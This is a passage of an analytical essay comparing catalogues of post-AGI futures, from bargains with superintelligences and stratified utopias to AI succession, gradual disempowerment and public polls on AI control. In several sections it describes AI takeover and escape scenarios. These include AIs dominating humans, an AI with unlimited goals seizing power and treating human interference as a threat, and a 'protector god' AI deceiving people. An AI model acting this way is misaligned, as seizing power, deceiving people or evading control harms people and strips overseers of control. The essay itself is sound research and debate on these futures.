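Checking the result is even harder. Nardo, writing about the related problem of idealised values, quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A vastly enhanced version of Carlsmith shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce around tiny machines. It admits that the machines probably aren't conscious and that it can't explain their appeal. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but his enhanced self would consider that a terrible mistake. He has no obvious way to tell whether his enhanced self is wiser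 or the enhancement went wrong.

Other proposals in this cluster give each person or group an AI that extrapolates only their own preferences. The AIs could then bargain, or take part in a simulated democratic debate, as the AI researcher Jan Leike has suggested. Nobody would have to trust a single process with the whole future. But an AI that represents someone's wishes can also shape them in ways that are hard to notice.

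Separate AIs would also be worse than CEV at correcting mistakes that everyone makes. Agents working for the citizens of a slave-owning society might have negotiated the prices of slaves without questioning slavery. CEV could in principle extrapolate far enough to expose such an error. But the further it extrapolated, the more its answer might resemble the one Carlsmith couldn't understand.

### Bargaining for a share of the cosmos

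In visions of a cosmic bargain, humans are much weaker than superintelligent AIs, which could take everything, so they accept a limited region in which they can live well. Even one star system would be vast by human standards, so this is less of a defeat than it may sound.

Humans might get such a deal by threatening not to release the AIs or by ensuring that a conflict would harm both sides. An AI might also spare humans to show other powerful AIs that it keeps its promises to the weak. But humans have the most leverage before the AIs become powerful, and the agreement has to hold long after that.

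*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a dilemma in bargaining with an AI. If people can't understand an AI's mind well enough to know that it will keep its word, they shouldn't trust it. If they can, they could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need a bargain. The second half of this argument is weaker, because checking that an AI will keep one promise might be easier than giving it good values. The paper's doubt that this would be a negotiation is more convincing. A superintelligence might simply decide what to offer, and people would have to accept it.

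Humans might also divide the cosmos among themselves. *Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) proposes giving near space to ordinary, or "mundane", human values and distant space to unusual, or "exotic", ones. A finite amount of resources close to Earth would satisfy mundane values, such as raising children, going to parties and protecting sacred places. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, can always use more resources, wherever those are.

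Nardo describes ten levels that extend outwards from Earth. The innermost is today's world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. Further out, people live for centuries, then change their bodies, then live in simulations. Near the edge there might be huge numbers of minds in constant bliss. The outermost level might contain only matter arranged to satisfy some ideal, with nobody there to experience it.

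A small model shows why both sides could accept this. Let *x* be the fraction of near resources that goes to exotic values and *y* the fraction of distant resources that does. Each side values its preferred resources 100 times as much as the others:

- mundane satisfaction: 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- exotic satisfaction: *x* + 100*y*

If the two sides split everything equally, each gets 50.5. If the side with mundane values gets everything nearby and the side with exotic values gets everything distant, each gets 100 out of a possible 101, or about 99%. The gain comes entirely from their different preferences. If the mundane side also came to value distant galaxies 100 times as much as nearby resources, the two totals would always add up to 101, so one side could get more than 50.5 only if the other got less.

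Nardo puts the probability of a stratified utopia at about 5%, from four estimates:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% |
| They still want different resources when the division happens | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

The product is 5.1%. Nardo calls the multiplication naive and says the estimates could easily shift. The last condition limits the total most, because the probability would be only 30% even if the other three were certain.

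A commenter accused Nardo of starting from an attractive future and then looking for arguments that it would happen, and Nardo largely accepted the criticism. Nardo had argued that markets, negotiation, an autocrat with mixed values and even war could all lead to the division. The commenter expected the winner of a war to take everything, which seems more likely, especially if nobody can defend a distant galaxy.

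The commenter also pointed out that some people's ideal worlds are intolerable to others. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, while another would find a world fully managed by AI to be torture. Nardo thinks such conflicts are rare, but mentions a more familiar one. Some people would mourn if the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to rebuild it. Both groups have mundane values but want the same place, so giving them more galaxies would not resolve the conflict.

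Liberal pluralists would also find the plan's secrecy hard to accept. Nardo wants "firewalls" that stop people on the inner levels from learning about the outer ones, because the knowledge could make ordinary life seem trivial. People could move outwards when they died, if they would endorse this on reflection. But people can't choose to leave for a place they aren't allowed to know about. Tegmark's protector god deceives people for similar reasons, and the same objection applies.

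### Destination or process?

Stratified utopia and the cosmic bargain each specify a lasting division of resources. Other visions describe how decisions should be made and leave the result open. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls a vision a "destination" if it names an end state and a "generator" if it names a process. Liberal pluralism is a generator because it allows people to leave a community but doesn't specify which communities should exist. Viatopia and CEV are also generators, although CEV could end by choosing a destination.

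One advantage of a process is that its designers don't need to know what the best future is. But the process needs protection, and to keep options open, a society might have to forbid anyone from closing them. A future majority could repeal that rule and impose its own values forever, but making the rule impossible to repeal would itself be a permanent choice.

One answer is to make the rule hard but not impossible to change, as constitutions do. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares his proposal to the United States Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of deliberating that allows experiments rather than locking in a particular outcome.

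How well this works depends on how long the rule has to last. Like Bostrom's plateau, a rule with a small but constant chance of repeal will probably last for some centuries but not forever. That could be long enough for a viatopia, especially if superintelligence shortens the period of reflection, but not for liberal pluralists who want the right to leave to last forever. They have to accept either at least one permanent rule or that the right will probably disappear someday.

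The map's author favours liberal pluralism and accepts the permanent rule as the least restrictive one available, because mistakes made under it can still be corrected. Many mistakes could be, but not all. If a community created trillions of digital minds that were unable to want a different life, letting other communities live differently wouldn't undo that.

Waypoint futures have another version of the problem. Humanity may need a world government, a policy on settling space and rules for powerful AI before it can reflect safely, but these are among the decisions that reflection was supposed to inform. A society could make some of them temporary, for instance by banning settlement beyond the Solar System for a century, but it could hardly reverse the release of a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

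### Three beliefs behind the preferences

According to the map's author, arguments about visions often stem from three other disagreements. The first is about which threat from AI is worst. People who most fear misuse will tolerate more concentrated power, while those who most fear a permanent tyranny will want power spread widely. The second is about whether attack or defence will have the advantage, and the third is about whether moral truth exists and a capable reasoner could find it.

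An invented example shows how much one belief can matter. In a world of 1,000 independent communities, each has a 0.01% chance per year of attacking the rest with the worst weapon it can build. The chance of at least one attack in a given year is about 9.5%. If defence has the advantage, each attack does limited damage, so someone who values freedom can reasonably choose liberal pluralism.

If we change only the belief about defence, so that a single attack kills everyone, the chance of surviving 50 years falls to 0.7%. Under a single world authority with the same 0.01% annual risk, it would be 99.5%. The same person, who loves freedom as much as before, now has a strong reason to accept a singleton. The map qualifies its author's own preference in much the same way, saying that if attack turns out to have a lasting advantage, centralisation may be inevitable, and the best hope would be an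 authority with good values that can correct its mistakes.

The example leaves out what the authority might do to its own subjects. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) argues for a plural world because plural societies have historically proved resilient and done the most for people's wellbeing and freedom. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is different. But for most of that history, no small group could have destroyed civilisation. Nuclear weapons are the closest exception, and governments have worked hard to keep them from spreading. The history Naam cites is therefore good evidence about how singletons treat people, but weaker evidence about whether a plural world would survive.

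The belief about moral truth matters less than it first appears to. Even if a superintelligence could discover what is right, people wouldn't have to let a single process find the answer and act on it. Many independent groups could look for moral truth, as they do for scientific truth, and catch each other's errors. CEV wouldn't necessarily find moral truth, since it extrapolates what people would want. Even a correct answer would be of limited use if nobody could distinguish it from a confidently stated mistake.

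People can also agree on all three beliefs and still prefer different futures. Someone who considers self-government essential to a good life might accept a somewhat higher risk of extinction to keep it. The philosopher David Pearce wants to redesign the biology of pain so that future minds feel only different degrees of bliss. Someone who gives suffering enough weight could consider this more important than who is in charge.

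### What the map leaves out

The author admits that most of the visions describe a stable society but say little about the transition, the years when AI is powerful, institutions are unprepared and it is unsettled who will be in control. Plan A starts with the transition instead. *Introducing Plan A* presents a joint regulatory regime for AI as the plan's central element. People can already ask whether governments would join and obey such a regime, whereas they can't test a proposal for governing a distant galaxy.

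The author recommends faster progress on tools for reasoning, forecasting and negotiation rather than offering a full plan, since these tools would help in nearly every cluster. They could also help the wrong people, such as a group planning a coup, which needs good forecasts and reliable coordination.

The visions also include little about digital minds, which mostly appear as tools, threats or infrastructure. Taking the interests of digital minds into account could change how good several of the visions look. If the AI agents that negotiate on everyone's behalf are conscious, the abundance cluster might depend on a huge population working without pay or the right to refuse. A cosmic bargain that gives most of the universe to AIs might look more like a fair division than a surrender.

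Nearly all the sources come from AI safety, analytic philosophy and the effective altruist and rationalist communities. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and the rationalist community grew up around forums such as LessWrong. Ramsahoye calls meta-utopia arguably the nearest thing to a consensus on a good society after AGI, but he is describing much the same communities. The author would like to see visions from religious and non-Western thought, some of which might question the clusters' starting points. For example, in a tradition that puts duties to family and ancestors first, an unlimited right to leave could look like permission to abandon them.

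### Should AI take humanity's place?

The author left out visions of succession, in which humanity creates flourishing AI successors and hands the future to them. The author thought the topic would need a separate post because people disagree so strongly about whether succession is good. Supporters include Moravec and, in some of his writing, Hanson.

Supporters of succession mainly compare it to parents giving way to their children. Each generation thinks and lives differently from the last, and most people don't regard this as a catastrophe. Supporters see AI as the next generation on a much larger scale.

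The comparison has an obvious weakness, since human children continue the human line while AI successors might end it. A supporter could reply that after a million years of evolution and technology, our biological descendants might have less in common with us than an AI that learned from our books.

Another argument is about welfare. If conscious AIs could live happier lives than humans, and the same resources could support far more of them, a total utilitarian has a reason to prefer AIs. Someone who isn't a utilitarian but cares about knowledge or beauty could also prefer them, believing that AIs would achieve more of it.

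Whether succession is a good outcome depends on what the successors are like, and humans might not be able to find out. In Tegmark's descendants scenario, the last parents can't tell whether their robot children feel anything or will keep their values. Waiting too long would lose time, but handing over the future to the wrong successors may leave nobody to correct the mistake.

Other opponents object even to successors who are conscious and kind. They want AI to strengthen human understanding and decision-making, not replace them, because they see agency as part of what makes a life go well. On this view, losing control of the future is a harm even if the successors treat everyone perfectly. The argument is strongest for people who want that control. It applies less to a future in which humans freely chose to give it up, although people born afterwards would have had no say.

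Competition might lead to succession regardless of what anyone prefers. Nardo reports that Hanson expects competition eventually to favour whoever can plan furthest ahead. AIs could easily be better at this than humans. A peaceful handover would then be preferable to a fight that humans were bound to lose. But succession would still only be the lesser evil, and nobody would have a reason to hurry it.

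The welfare argument also supports creating successors much more than it supports removing humans. Nardo cites a model by Hanson and colleagues in which humanity could reach between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies before meeting alien civilisations. Even at the lower figure, if humans kept the whole Milky Way, their successors would have 99.999% of the galaxies. Supporters of full replacement would have to explain why the successors need the Milky Way too. They could argue that no promise to protect humans would hold for billions of years, but that is a reason for humans to refuse the handover.

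## The same future placed in different catalogues

A supporter and an opponent of succession can picture exactly the same future, and what they call it will still depend on which catalogue they have read. The table places four futures in fourteen catalogues:

- conscious AIs replace humans and flourish
- AIs replace humans, and nothing is conscious
- humans live in comfort but decide nothing important
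- one government or company commands an obedient superintelligence

The placements are this report's own, based on the definitions in each catalogue, and several are judgement calls. "Closest" marks a poor fit. The last column shows which futures share a heading.

| Catalogue | Conscious AIs replace humans | Unconscious AIs replace humans | Comfortable humans decide nothing important | One owner commands a superintelligence | Put together |
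|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Posthumanity | Extinction | Posthumanity | Posthumanity | All but the unconscious AIs |
| Baum and colleagues | Technological transformation | Technological transformation | Technological transformation | Technological transformation | All four |
| Garreau | Heaven or Hell | Hell | Heaven or Hell | *No clear place* | Depends on the reader's values |
| Tegmark | Descendants or conquerors | Descendants or conquerors | Benevolent dictator or protector god | Enslaved god | Both replacements, until he asks about consciousness |
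| Aaronson and Barak | Paperclipalypse | Paperclipalypse | Singularia | *No clear place* | Both replacements |
| Mowshowitz | Aligned AGIs in control, or AGI-induced catastrophe | AGI-induced catastrophe | Aligned AGIs in control | Human control, or human-induced catastrophe | Depends on what counts as a catastrophe |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | An AI that enjoys its paper clips (closest) | An AI that makes paper clips and feels nothing | Human retirement (closest) | A few AI developers rule the world | None |
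| *Ranking the endgames of AI development* | Everyone dies | Everyone dies | AI Takeover with positive externalities | ASI Aligned to Creators | Both replacements |
| GLOBAÏA | No human control, no human wellbeing to plot | No human control, no human wellbeing to plot | Little control, high wellbeing | High control, any level of wellbeing | Both replacements |
| Haqq-Misra and colleagues | *No place* | *No place* | Deus Ex Machina or Out of Eden (closest) | *No place* | None |
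| Centre for Future Generations | Loss of Control (closest) | Loss of Control (closest) | *No clear place* | Silicon Blackmail or Arms Race (closest) | Both replacements |
| Takahashi | Singleton, multipolar or ecosystem | Singleton, multipolar or ecosystem | Singleton, multipolar or ecosystem | Singleton | Possibly all four |
| Pavel and colleagues | The Wild Frontier or The AGI Coup | The Wild Frontier or The AGI Coup | Any scenario in which development doesn't halt | The New '90s, Authoritarian Advantage or The AGI Coup | Both replacements |
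| *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* | *Left out on purpose* | *No place* | Cosmic bargain (closest) | *No place* | None |

### Joyful successors and empty machinery

Aaronson and Barak's last question is whether things go well for humans, so a future without humans counts as a failure no matter what replaces them. A galaxy of joyful AIs and a galaxy of unconscious machinery are both classified as Paperclipalypse. Tegmark's scenario names also fail to distinguish these futures, but his question about consciousness splits the descendants and conquerors scenarios into conscious and unconscious versions.

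Another reason Paperclipalypse fits the joyful AIs poorly is that Aaronson and Barak describe its AIs as hostile or indifferent to human existence, with no morality comparable to ours. If the AIs shared human values and outlived a humanity that had chosen to have no more children, they wouldn't match this description, but the tree has no other place for them.

The two replacements fall into different families in Bostrom's catalogue only if conscious AIs count as a meaningful replacement for humanity. So two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether humanity went extinct.

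The endgame ranking treats AI welfare inconsistently. Its best endgame differs from its fourth partly in whether AIs' interests might count, but its tenth, in which everyone dies, covers both thriving AI successors and dead machinery. Anyone who thinks AI welfare matters in the best future has a reason to split the tenth endgame too.

### One owner under many headings

The catalogues differ even more in where they place the future with a single owner. Tegmark puts it under the same heading however the owner behaves, Mowshowitz classifies it by whether the result is a catastrophe, and Pavel and colleagues classify it largely by the owner's nationality. Haqq-Misra and colleagues ruled this future out before they had any scenarios.

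An obedient superintelligence doesn't fit naturally into Aaronson and Barak's tree. If its owner is cruel, the nearest world is probably AI-Dystopia, and life for the owner's subjects might be no better than under a hostile AI.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Most catalogues have an entry that seems to fit a future in which humans are comfortable but decide nothing important, though many of these entries involve an AI that visibly rules. In Conn's summary of the benevolent dictator, for example, everybody knows that the AI runs society. Humans could also end up comfortable and without important decisions to make if no ruler took over.

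Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described such a route in 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment. In the usual story, AIs suddenly become much more capable or betray humans in a coordinated way. In *Position*, the conference version of their paper, they contrast gradual disempowerment with that story, and their argument requires neither event.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, the argument starts from the claim that economies and governments now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* stresses that people can strike, rebel or not turn up for work, threats that lose most of their force once AI does the work.

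The decline would begin when a financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, or a politician wins an election with an AI adviser, and competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. At each step, handing over another decision makes sense for whoever does it.

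Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises what Kulveit and colleagues expect in three areas. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces much of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, an AI-run bureaucracy governs effectively but has no working mechanism for democratic participation. These areas also affect each other. An economy that doesn't need workers can put pressure on a government, which then has less reason to protect workers.

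According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, humans could lose control of the future even if every AI followed its operator's goals. For example, a media company's AI might make programmes as addictive as possible because the company wants it to.

The process might also begin before AIs compete with people directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people working alone would first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams were more efficient but their work expressed different values, human values could lose influence while humans still had the jobs.

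Comfort is only one possible result. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which people lose their jobs and can't afford basic necessities. 80,000 Hours mentions extinction as the extreme case, but also says some kinds of disempowerment could look like utopia, with benevolent AIs managing a happy society.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count delegating decisions to AIs as permanent disempowerment only once people no longer have a realistic way to replace the AIs or revise the arrangement. That could happen even if people remained prosperous.

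### Would powerful people give up power?

The main objection is that people with power usually want to keep it. Shareholders and ministers could ask trustworthy AI advisers whether they would eventually lose their influence under a new arrangement, and reject it if so. Selfishness would be enough reason to do this, even if they didn't cooperate or care about humanity. Most people might still lose their influence, but it would pass to other humans. If this is right, gradual change leads to a world that a few people rule through obedient AIs.

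Defenders of the argument reply that competition puts cautious groups at a disadvantage. For example, two rival groups might have equally good AIs. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its humans must stay in charge. The first AI has more options, so its group should win, though it may no longer have humans in charge.

How much this matters depends on how much human control slows growth. Suppose that people make the final decisions in half the economy's companies, measured by size, and that these companies grow by 5% a year. The other half leaves decisions to AI and grows by 10%. After 50 years, the human-run companies are more than eleven times as large, but their share of the economy has fallen from 50% to 9%. If they had grown by 9% a year, their share would still be 39%.

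The example also shows that people can be both comfortable and irrelevant. Nobody in the human-run companies became poorer, and the companies' owners might see little reason to complain.

The objection is strong where asking for advice takes little effort and slow decisions do little harm, as in most constitutional questions. It is weaker in war or finance, where waiting an hour for a human could mean losing. But an owner who leaves every such decision to an AI could still decide how to spend the profits, provided the AI remains loyal and the state protects the owner's property. The case for total disempowerment therefore needs an explanation of how owners lose their wealth or their ability to use it. Without one, the case for a dangerous concentration of power among humans is more convincing.

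Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it. They leave out that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He borrows the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. The expectation of very powerful AI could similarly provoke an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before such AI existed.

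This is a good reason to doubt that humans would quietly become irrelevant. Disempowerment is still possible, because people resist most when they can see a loss, and many would gain in the early stages. Conflict could also speed up the process if each side gave its AIs more authority to beat the other.

### Why end states hide the path

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that gradual loss of control has no single responsible agent or defining event. This makes it hard to identify in a catalogue of end states. In its early years, a society on this path could look just like Futurama, with useful AI tools, rising incomes and familiar institutions. Decades later it might look like Singularia or AI-Dystopia, though nobody could say which year it changed.

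A commenter named matt wrote under Aaronson and Barak's essay that one camp in AI alignment worries about Futurama versus AI-Dystopia, and another about Singularia versus Paperclipalypse. Gradual disempowerment could begin as the first camp's concern and end as the second's, so each camp might leave it to the other.

Mowshowitz's eight stages do describe a path, but he puts two stages in which AGIs escape between the one where humans control all the AGIs that matter and the one where AGIs control the future. If Duvenaud is right, humans could lose control of the future without any AGI escaping. Takahashi's ecosystem is closer to gradual disempowerment, since people there depend on many AIs that nobody can shut down. But he defines it by the limits on AI's abilities, and gradual disempowerment could also happen in his multipolar world.

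Pavel and colleagues' grid could hide the process completely. If AI made the United States richer and stronger while even its leaders lost their influence over decisions, the result would still count as The New '90s.

### Control over what?

"Control" means different things in these cases. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways humans could lose power to AI. Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power to make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. (A basketball coach also has power over the players, but with their consent and for their benefit.) Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or form relationships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

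People who live comfortably but decide nothing important are disenfranchised without being incapacitated. By Bales's definition, humanity isn't disenfranchised as long as even one human dictator, such as the single owner, decides where civilisation goes. The dictator can still dominate everyone else, so whether some humans control others needs to be a separate question, as does whether AIs obey their operators.

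| World | Do AIs obey humans? | Do some humans control the rest? | Can people run their own lives? | Do any humans steer civilisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment in comfort | Yes | Possibly | Mostly | No |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | No | No | Within the AI's rules | No |
| Tegmark's zookeeper | No | No | No | No |
| Superintelligence with a kind owner | Yes | Yes | As long as the owner allows it | Only the owner |
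| Superintelligence with a cruel owner | Yes | Yes | No | Only the owner |
| Obedient AIs under a working democracy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No two columns have the same answers, so control has at least four axes. GLOBAÏA's single axis for human control can't distinguish the kind owner's world from the democracy unless it also measures how many people share that control.

Even control over one's own life is hard to measure. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes disempowerment from deference, so following an AI's advice doesn't by itself mean losing control. But Bales notes that AIs could steer civilisation by shaping what people believe and want. People might then make every decision themselves and be satisfied with results that the AIs had effectively chosen.

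One kind of loss can lead to another, but it doesn't have to. Bales points out that AIs could become much more capable without taking anything from humans, just as a researcher who cures cancer gets rich while patients get healthier. AIs would have a reason to dominate people if they wanted human labour or feared interference. Domination would make sense only if they were strong enough to control humans but not so strong that humans were useless and harmless to them. Even then, trade might take fewer resources and be safer than force.

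Much also depends on the AIs' goals. An AI that only has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute has little use for power over civilisation, but one with the goal of having as much money as possible, forever, has a reason to seize that power and might treat even minor human interference as a threat.

### Which axes move together?

Whether machines are conscious is the axis most independent of the others. In each of the four futures, AIs could in principle behave the same way whether or not they felt anything, so nobody could infer the answer from who was in charge or how well humans lived. Whether anyone at all is conscious is less independent, because if humans survive, the answer is yes.

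Survival and control are linked more closely. Extinct humans can't make new decisions, though Bales allows that AIs might carry out a plan humans had left behind. Humans can survive without control, but they would probably be in more danger, because many important decisions would no longer be made by people who want humanity to continue.

Comfort and control over civilisation are independent at any one time, so GLOBAÏA is right to plot them separately. Over centuries, they are more likely to move together, because people who can't defend their comfort keep it only while somebody else has a reason to provide it. A comfortable but powerless humanity could therefore later become poor or extinct.

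Expansion into space could happen in any of the four futures. If AIs have goals that always require more resources, expansion is likely to accompany loss of control, since those goals would give them a reason both to take over and to expand. A human owner with equally large ambitions might expand just as far.

One kind of control can even increase while another decreases. Better control over AI systems makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also gives anyone who wants to rule other people a more dependable tool. Both changes would look like progress on a single axis of human control.

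## Using a catalogue to state what one wants

Tegmark wants people to ask what future they want, not just what will happen, and then try to create it. Forecasts can't show what people want, since a person may badly want a future they think is unlikely. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a paper about measuring which jobs AI could do, similarly distinguishes measuring from wanting. It recommends that each group work out what it wants and why, so that people can debate the competing visions instead of leaving the choice to whoever has the most power.

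A catalogue makes it easier for people to say what they want, because reacting to a described world takes less effort than inventing one. But their reactions depend on how that world is described, and their wishes may conflict in ways they haven't noticed.

### Tegmark's survey of his readers

When *Life 3.0* appeared in 2017, the Future of Life Institute, of which Tegmark is president, put a survey online with six questions about what people want:

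- Do you want superintelligence?
- If it arrives, who should be in control?
- If you get an AI helper, do you want it to be conscious?
- What should a future civilisation strive for?
- Do you want life to spread into the cosmos?
- Which of the twelve scenarios do you prefer?

The institute published the answers of the first 14,866 people as charts, with no percentages in the text, so they can't be compared precisely with later polls.

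Exact figures wouldn't represent the public anyway, because the respondents chose themselves. Suppose a country is evenly split on superintelligence, but four in every thousand supporters answer the survey and only one in every thousand opponents does. Then 80% of the answers would favour superintelligence. With 14,866 answers, the usual margin of error would be less than one percentage point, yet the result would be wrong by 30 points. More answers wouldn't reduce that error if supporters were still four times as likely to respond.

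Pollsters can avoid this problem by recruiting people at random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adults from a panel recruited this way, and its results are a much better guide to public opinion than those of 14,866 volunteers. However, one of its main questions was about expectations. 17% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next decade, and 42% expected a negative one. These figures don't show what kind of future either group would like.

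### What Americans want from superhuman AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a survey that comes closer to Tegmark's first question. The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes a sample of 2,000 US adults, reached by text message and online panel and weighted to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" can pursue complex goals by itself and performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" performs significantly better than the best humans on nearly all cognitive tasks. Respondents also read that supporters expect great benefits and critics warn of serious risks. The table combines figures from the full report and from the Future of Life Institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation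 (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

| View on development | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute published the poll alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Tegmark says 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", but the other 95% include people with ambiguous views and roughly 11% who would leave development to normal business processes. The 64% in the first two rows is a better measure of opposition to the current course, and about half of that group would accept superhuman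 AI if it were safe.

Respondents also rated reasons for and against building superhuman AI. The share who saw a good reason to build it was 67% for solving major scientific problems, 66% for creating abundance, and 56% for exploring and colonising space. The last figure is related to Tegmark's question about the cosmos, but someone could want life to spread without wanting superhuman AI to spread it. Sixty-six percent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build it, while 23% considered it a bad reason. Some of the 23% may have thought the danger too remote, and others may have misread the question.

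The survey also helps explain why it is hard to correct for the bias among Tegmark's volunteers. People who work in AI or use it daily were unusually likely to support unrestricted development, but people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do were more cautious. For superhuman AI, 72% of high scorers were in the first two rows, compared with 49% of low scorers. A book about AI probably attracts both enthusiasts and well-informed people who are cautious, and it is hard to know which group was larger.

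### Control, work and the price of caution

Other polls cover parts of a scenario. In *AI Principles* (2026), a Future of Life Institute poll of 1,004 likely US voters, 77% preferred a statement that AI must stay under human control, and 11% preferred one that it should run with more independence. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that in the summer of 2026, fewer than one in ten of 5,154 US adults would let AI make the final decision, without supervision, on more ordinary matters such as hiring, loans and parole.

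People are less attached to human control when politicians hold it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries, and 38% agreed that AI would make better decisions than elected governments about how AI affects their lives, while 28% disagreed. The respondents came from an online recruitment site and two thirds were under 35, so they don't represent any country. Someone who agreed could also want an off switch, because they might distrust AI in general but distrust their government even more.

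The same researchers asked participants to choose between two future societies in which AI handles most tasks. In the "Guaranteed Jobs Society", everyone has work with shorter hours and better conditions. In the "Guaranteed Income Society", work is no longer central to life. Participants preferred the first by 52% to 39%. Its supporters mentioned purpose, identity and companionship, while supporters of the second wanted to do meaningful things without having to work to survive.

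In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans a similar question about a world where robots and AI do almost all paid work. The most popular arrangement was for every citizen to own an equal share of the machines. Few people welcomed the chance to pursue their interests, and even among younger people and non-voters the figure was below 30%. Tegmark's egalitarian utopia combines common ownership with life without jobs, so many Americans might like the common ownership but not the lack of jobs.

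These polls mostly leave out what people would have to give up. Fathom's *AI Governance* includes it. Respondents rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then rated versions that mentioned a cost, and finally chose between principles that might conflict. Accountability for harm still had 87% support when the question mentioned liability risks for companies. Although 83% wanted to slow AGI development until people understand the risks better, only 49% preferred international coordination on AGI to full American control over the country's own AI, while 41% preferred full control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), which gives the sample as 2,036 people, reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control.

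*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that citizens generally prefer international rules to national ones, though the preference varies by country. This is consistent with Fathom's result, since a person can like international rules in general and still object to losing control over a particular decision. Together the results suggest that a scenario such as "the world agrees to stop" will look more popular if its description leaves out who gives up what.

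### One reader's answers

None of these polls shows whether a person's wishes fit together. A reader can check this with Tegmark's questions and the twelve scenarios.

Suppose someone reads Conn's one-sentence summaries and likes the enslaved god scenario best, because humans control the AI and use it to produce "unimaginable technology and wealth". She then answers the first five questions and crosses out every scenario that conflicts with an answer, but keeps those that might or might not conflict.

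| Question | Her answer | Scenarios she strikes out |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want superintelligence? | Yes | Egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion, self-destruction |
| Who should be in control? | Humans | Libertarian utopia, benevolent dictator, protector god, zookeeper, conquerors, descendants |
| Should an AI helper be conscious? | No, because no conscious being should have to serve her | Enslaved god |
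| What should civilisation strive for? | As little suffering as possible | None that she hasn't already struck out |
| Should life spread into the cosmos? | Yes | Gatekeeper |

The protector god is ruled out because people under it only feel that they are in control. The gatekeeper passes the second question because it overrules humans on only one matter. It fails the last because, in Conn's summary, it stops technological progress forever, which she thinks would keep humanity in the Solar System.

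Her original favourite, the enslaved god, fails because she is convinced that anything so intelligent would be conscious, a question Tegmark leaves open. She wants a superintelligence, wants it to obey humans and doesn't want a conscious being to serve her. If she is right about consciousness, she can't have all three.

She might reply that an AI that enjoyed its work wouldn't be a slave. Enjoying the work would remove the suffering, but the AI's designers would have chosen its preferences for their own convenience. She has to decide whether she objects to unhappy servants or to creating a conscious being to serve.

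Since no scenario is left, she can give up one answer or belief at a time and see what comes back.

| What she gives up | Scenarios that come back |
|---|---|
| The wish for superintelligence | Egalitarian utopia, 1984 |
| Human control | Benevolent dictator, protector god, descendants, conquerors |
| The objection to conscious servants | Enslaved god |
| The belief that a superintelligence would be conscious | Enslaved god |
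| The wish for life to spread into space | Gatekeeper |

The conquerors scenario comes back into consideration because the conquerors might kill everyone painlessly, and a world without humans has no human suffering. She obviously doesn't want this. The first five questions don't cover whether humanity should survive, so she needs to add that question.

If she cares least about space, the gatekeeper is the smallest concession. But it would give her none of the technology and wealth that attracted her to the enslaved god. Her "yes" to the first question was too broad, because she wants a superintelligence only if it makes people's lives much better.

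The enslaved god scenario comes back in two rows, once because she changes her morals and once because she changes her mind about a fact. A friend who shared all her wishes but doubted that machines could be conscious would have kept it from the start. The two might think they had different values when they disagreed only about that fact. Supporters of different positive visions may likewise disagree about attack and defence rather than about values.

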